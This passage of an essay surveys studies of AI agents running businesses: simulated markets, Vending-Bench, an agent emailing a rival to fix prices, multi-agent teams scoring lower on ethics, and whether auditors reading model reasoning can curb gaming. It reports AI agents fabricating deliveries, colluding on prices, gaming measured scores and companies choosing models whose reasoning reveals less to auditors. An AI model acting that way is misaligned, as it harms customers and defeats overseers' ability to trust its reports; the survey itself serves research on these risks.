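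A company that replaces its staff with AI loses the people who might have felt bad about gaming. But people could lose influence without any gaming, for instance if honest AI-run companies stopped needing them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted throughout. One possible interruption is a run of corporate scandals bad enough to frighten off customers and investors.

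Whether competition favors gaming depends on what the market pays for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. New agents, given altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions, replaced those that went bankrupt. Nobody told the agents how the market worked or how they were doing.

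One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. At the start, the average agent lost about 210 units a round in either market. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the first market. It fell from 37 to 10 percent in the second because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Accuracy also drifted up to 67 percent in a third group, where agents were removed at random, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the rise in the first market.

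The second market neither rewarded nor penalized wrong answers, and accuracy fell along with the cost of writing. A market resembles the second when customers can't check a product's quality, and is closer to the first when they can. So competition selects for whatever scores well, as Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues say, but in the first market good work scored well.

### Companies made of AI agents

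Early AI-run businesses made too many basic mistakes to game anything. In Backlund and Petersson (2025), *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, it acted as if deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine and tried to close the business. It then sent an emergency complaint about the fees it was still being charged. This fits Marklund and colleagues' point that causing a catastrophe requires competence.

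Later agents could do more. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, each maximizing its own net income. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), an agent running a vending business emailed a rival to propose common prices, including $3.00 for water. Price-fixing is a clear case of gaming because it raises profits without giving customers anything in return. But one email doesn't show how common such conduct is.

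The most direct comparison is in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents with jobs such as manager, analyst and programmer. Ten tasks required a consulting proposal in a situation where a real company had faced a US enforcement action. One required software to recommend news articles, where false stories drew more views. The last required a policy on which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending her home.

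Each result received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. The ethics score works somewhat like an audit measure. It reflected the developer's published principles for the consulting proposals, and misinformation shown or sepsis cases missed for the software. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents using the same model.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
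|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams achieved better business results but behaved less ethically on all three kinds of task. Refusals explain only about 22 percent of the ethics gap in consulting. The rest of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that engaged with the request. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical.

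A team of agents behaved worse than a single agent with the same training, and the transcripts suggest why. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and an agent asked only for a financial forecast didn't think about who might get hurt. Agents that did raise concerns often got no answer, and colleagues then dropped them from later emails. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Human organizations fail in similar ways.

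The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. Neither GPT model tested showed a consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-Mini struggled to work in a team. All of these models are now well behind the latest ones, so the results are better evidence that working in a team can change a model's behavior than of how large that change is today.

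The figures also show a problem for honest companies. Teams using Opus 4.5 scored higher on ethics than teams using Opus 4.1, by 0.50 in consulting, 0.21 in news and 0.17 in sepsis, but lower on business, by 0.58, 0.14 and 0.16. A client who saw only the business score would, on average, have hired the less ethical team for all three tasks. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which ethics and business conflict, so the results don't show how often real companies face such a choice. When they do, more ethical models will help only if somebody rewards the companies that use them.

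### What would have to go right

Auditors can use AI too, but this will hold the gaming share down only if auditing improves at least as fast as gaming and the auditor stays independent. Wang and Huang argue that auditing will fall behind because agents can combine their tools. Suppose every tool and every pair of tools creates one thing to check. An agent with 10 tools then creates 55 things to check, and one with 100 tools creates 5,050. An auditor who can make five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of the first agent's list but only 10 percent of the second's.

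An auditor doesn't have to check everything, however. The engineers in Gujarat repeated a random 20 percent of readings. If a company can't guess which 10 percent of its conduct an auditor will examine, it has to worry about all of it. This works only if the penalties are large enough to make up for the low chance of being checked. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) notes that lax oversight can itself make manipulation easier, so a company may game more once it learns that checks are rare.

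AI-run companies may also be easier to investigate than human-run ones, because auditors can read a model's written reasoning but can't read an executive's thoughts. The study of vending rivals used one language model to list the checkable claims in an email and another to search the sender's written reasoning for deliberate deception. This advantage lasts only while the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model made its decisions, and penalizing companies for what it reveals gives them a reason to use models that reveal less. Christiano adds that an automated auditor could develop the same faults as the systems it checks.

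Training models to be honest could reduce gaming even where auditing is weak. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent gives some weight to the measured score and the rest to what the principal wants. If the weight on the score were zero, weak auditing would do no harm. Wang and Huang call better auditing and better training complements, but their formula implies that each matters less as the other improves. Honest models would therefore partly make up for poor auditors. Their honesty would have to survive the division of work into narrow tasks, which it did in only two of Shen and colleagues' three settings. It would also have to survive any further training for sales, and owners would have to resist switching to a less honest model that earns more.

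More room for real improvement could make gaming unnecessary. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers people who can both game and improve, judged by a rule that sees only what they report. In one model, it proves that some simple weighted score classifies everyone correctly and leads everyone who can improve to qualify. A regulator would have to find the right weights and keep updating them as companies discover new ways to game. The company must also have useful work left to do, which seems more likely for a boiler maker that can keep making safer boilers than for a hospital that records birth weights.

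Liability can make owners care about harm that no measure captures. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the cost of deceptive marketing and disinformation, while the organization responsible pays only if a court finds it liable. Suppose a deception earns a company $10 million and courts catch one case in 20. Damages must exceed $200 million to make the deception unprofitable. A company worth $50 million can't pay that, so its owners' loss is limited, as an executive's is with stock options. Compulsory insurance or personal liability for owners would reduce the problem, if a court can establish who was responsible for what the agents did.

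Some penalties might not need a court. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) looks at reputation penalties that the operator of an online marketplace could impose on AI agents trading there. Losing customers may deter a company that plans to stay in business under its own name, but it will do much less to deter an AI-run company that can close and reopen the next day as a new seller. The marketplace would therefore also have to know who is behind each account.
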